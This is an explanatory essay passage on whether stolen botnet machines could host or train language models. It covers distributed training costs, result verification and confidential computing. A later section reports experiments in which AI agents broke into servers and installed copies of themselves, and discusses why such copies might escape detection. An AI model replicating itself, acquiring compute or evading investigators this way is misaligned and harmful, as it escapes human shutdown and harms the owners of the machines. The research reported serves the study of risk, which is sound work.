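Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the machine also stores a proposed change to every parameter and a running record of earlier changes. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 430 GB for 27 billion parameters. By that rule, a 4 GB host could train a model with at most 250 million parameters, even if the host did nothing else.

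In ordinary large-scale training, machines combine their changes to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method for training across distant sites, combines changes less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps before the sites average their changes. With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites communicate about a hundredth as often as in ordinary training. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse.

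*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo from a team at Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. If a site failed, the run lost only that site's recent work.

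This makes training much more tolerant of distance and failures, but a botnet of small machines is still unsuitable. Every site holds a complete copy of the model, so the memory requirement stays the same. The connections were also fast by home standards. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of changes for a 12-billion-parameter model is 24 GB. Sending it takes about a minute and a half at 2 gigabits per second and about 2.7 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home or small office. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) still treats communication as a bottleneck on consumer-grade connections.

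The company Prime Intellect has come closer to volunteer computing. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, with a related method on hardware from contributors on several continents. But these contributors wanted the run to succeed, unlike the owners of hijacked machines. They also supplied data-centre graphics cards, which makes them more like a few of the owners in the ShadowRay case than like the owners of Smominru's half a million machines.

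Adapting an existing model takes much less traffic than training a new one. A machine can leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on. Yune and colleagues, who didn't carry out the training, calculate that the add-on for their model would be 22.6 MB instead of 54 GB. Sending 22.6 MB takes seconds on most connections, but each machine would still have to hold the whole original model.

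### False results and exposed secrets

Most answers from a language model are harder to check than a hash. The thief could run the same request on two machines and compare the answers, but that would halve his capacity. Some tasks are exceptions, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

This matters because defenders can join a botnet, as Dahan did when he sent false mining results. If that botnet had been running a language model, he could have sent plausible wrong answers, and the thief might not have noticed. In training, a false contribution could damage the model itself. Prime Intellect faced a milder version of this problem with INTELLECT-2 in 2025, when it took results from contributors it didn't control and had to develop a way to check them.

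A miner's files reveal little beyond the payment address. Anyone who examines a host running a language model may be able to read the thief's questions and the model's answers, and copy the model. The copying doesn't matter if anybody can already download the model, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had stolen a company's private model, or to an AI system trying to keep its own parameters from investigators.

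Some processors can protect a program and its data from the rest of the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested two such features on Intel server processors and found that they slowed several models by only 3% to 13%. The processor and the system around it have to support these features, and machines running Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008 rarely would.

### AI agents that copy themselves

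Some AI safety researchers worry more about an AI agent obtaining its own computing power than about a human stealing it. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has divided autonomous replication into separate abilities, including obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, and installing the model on new machines.

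Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested these steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a language model there. The most successful open model, Qwen3.6-27B, did this in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse (16 of 48). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied an openly available model rather than itself, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters.

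In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one rented machine to three others in turn, across several countries, in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy started the next attack without human help.

Every machine in that chain had a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. A larger model that Air and colleagues tested needed two such cards and about 119 GB of storage. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable cards, and that finding such servers that an agent could reach and break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their targets also had one easily exploited flaw each and no defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. The experiment shows that an agent can install itself on suitable hardware once it has found a way in, but not that it could take over thousands of such machines.

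Better models for smaller machines would weaken this limit. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined test results for more than 5,000 language models and argues that abilities once found only in the most advanced systems have spread to models that run on consumer devices. On Yune and colleagues' desktop, a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B already fits in 67 GB of ordinary memory, although it runs slowly. Air and colleagues say that a model of this size can run on a new high-end gaming card. A botnet of recent gaming computers could therefore do much more with language models than Smominru could have, and the 280,000 cards in Folding@home show that home users own a lot of this hardware.

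Breaking into machines is a separate obstacle, and a better exploit can get a thief onto more machines without making them more powerful. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main bottleneck for such worms as a supply of "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control. The report suggests that if AI helped a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop them, worms that damage data could plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra harm a year. But those worms don't need to run a language model on their victims' machines. EternalBlue, which Smominru's operators used, roughly fits the description of an elite exploit, yet the machines it gave them were mostly small and old.

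The usual reply to these worries is that rogue agents would have far less computing power than companies and governments, and would become easier to find as they grew. This is a good argument that stolen machines could not support an AI project to rival a large laboratory. It is weaker against a small number of agents that do harm in other ways, since a single suitable server can run one. ShadowRay's hundreds of compromised clusters also show that some machines with graphics cards are poorly protected.

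Smominru's income suggests that the coins from a large botnet could be worth more to an AI project than the botnet's processors. Smominru earned about $8,500 a day in January 2018. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for renting the card their smaller models used, that would pay for roughly 180 to 350 cards running around the clock. At the end of 2019 it earned $300 a day, which would pay for 6 to 12. These estimates combine old incomes with 2026 prices. Renting openly would expose the thief, or the agent, to the cloud provider's checks on payment and identity, and the provider could shut down all the machines at once.

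### Whether defenders would notice

A language model doesn't need to contact a mining pool, so lists of pool addresses wouldn't expose it. It also earns no coins automatically, so researchers couldn't use a wallet to estimate how much computing the thief had obtained. Very large file transfers and heavy use of the graphics cards are both often normal on an AI server. Air and colleagues found that their agents copied and set up models in many different ways, which would make the copies hard to detect by searching for one fixed pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

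Other signs of intrusion would be stronger than for mining. A file of 16 or 119 GB arriving on a small company's web server would be unusual, and so would a program using 20 GB of its memory. Memory is harder to share than processor time. When it runs out, a machine may slow down severely or stop a program, so the owner's work might fail instead of taking longer. Machines with large graphics cards are expensive, and their owners often have jobs queued for them. Someone whose job can't start because another program has filled the card's memory has a good reason to find out what that program is.

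A thief could reduce these signs by using a smaller model or fewer machines, but would then have less to gain from the theft.

No theft described in earlier sections is known to have involved running a language model on the victims' machines. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because investigators were mostly looking for miners.
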